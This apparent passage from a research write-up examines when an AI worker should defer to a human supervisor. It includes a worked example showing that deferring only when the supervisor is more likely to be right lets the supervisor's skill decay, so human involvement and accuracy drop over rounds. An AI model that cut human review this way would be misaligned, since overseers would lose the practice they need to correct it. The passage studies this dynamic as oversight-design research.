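| Questions should flow to the supervisor as ions cross a membrane, when pressure builds up on one side. | No search needed | Nothing, because the model could not name a case in which the idea changes what the worker does. |
| Needless questions make a supervisor less attentive, so the worker should ask fewer. | Research on alarm fatigue in hospitals | A recombination that applies a known effect to AI oversight. |
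| A supervisor who is rarely asked loses practice, so the worker should ask some questions just to keep them competent. | Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), on operators who lose skills when machines take over | A possible problem for any rule that tells the worker to ask only when the supervisor is more likely to be right. |

The third idea matches one of the researcher's own notes, so they work out an example. Each case needs a yes-or-no decision, and the worker's chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across cases. The supervisor's accuracy rises linearly from 50% after judging no cases in the previous round to 90% after judging all of them. The worker knows these chances and asks the supervisor whenever the supervisor is more likely to be right.

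In the first round, the supervisor is fully practised, the worker asks in 80% of cases, and together they are right 91% of the time. The supervisor then gets less practice and becomes worse, so the worker asks less often in the next round. The share of cases in which the worker asks falls by a fifth each round, reaching 11% in the tenth and approaching zero, while accuracy falls towards 75%. Always asking would have kept accuracy at 90%, so the rule that is best in each round ends up worse than simple obedience.

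The researcher asks the model for objections. The model replies that supervisors could practise on simulated cases, as pilots do, which would break the cycle. It also points out that economists and computer scientists already know that choosing the best immediate option can mean learning less. The researcher accepts both points and narrows the claim to jobs where simulated practice is a poor substitute for real cases.

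The remaining idea combines Bainbridge's point about loss of skill with a rule for when to defer. The researcher labels it a recombination for now. That label could change to extension if a search of forum comments and of research on delegating decisions to machines finds no earlier version of the result, and if real supervisors lose skill in roughly the way the example assumes.
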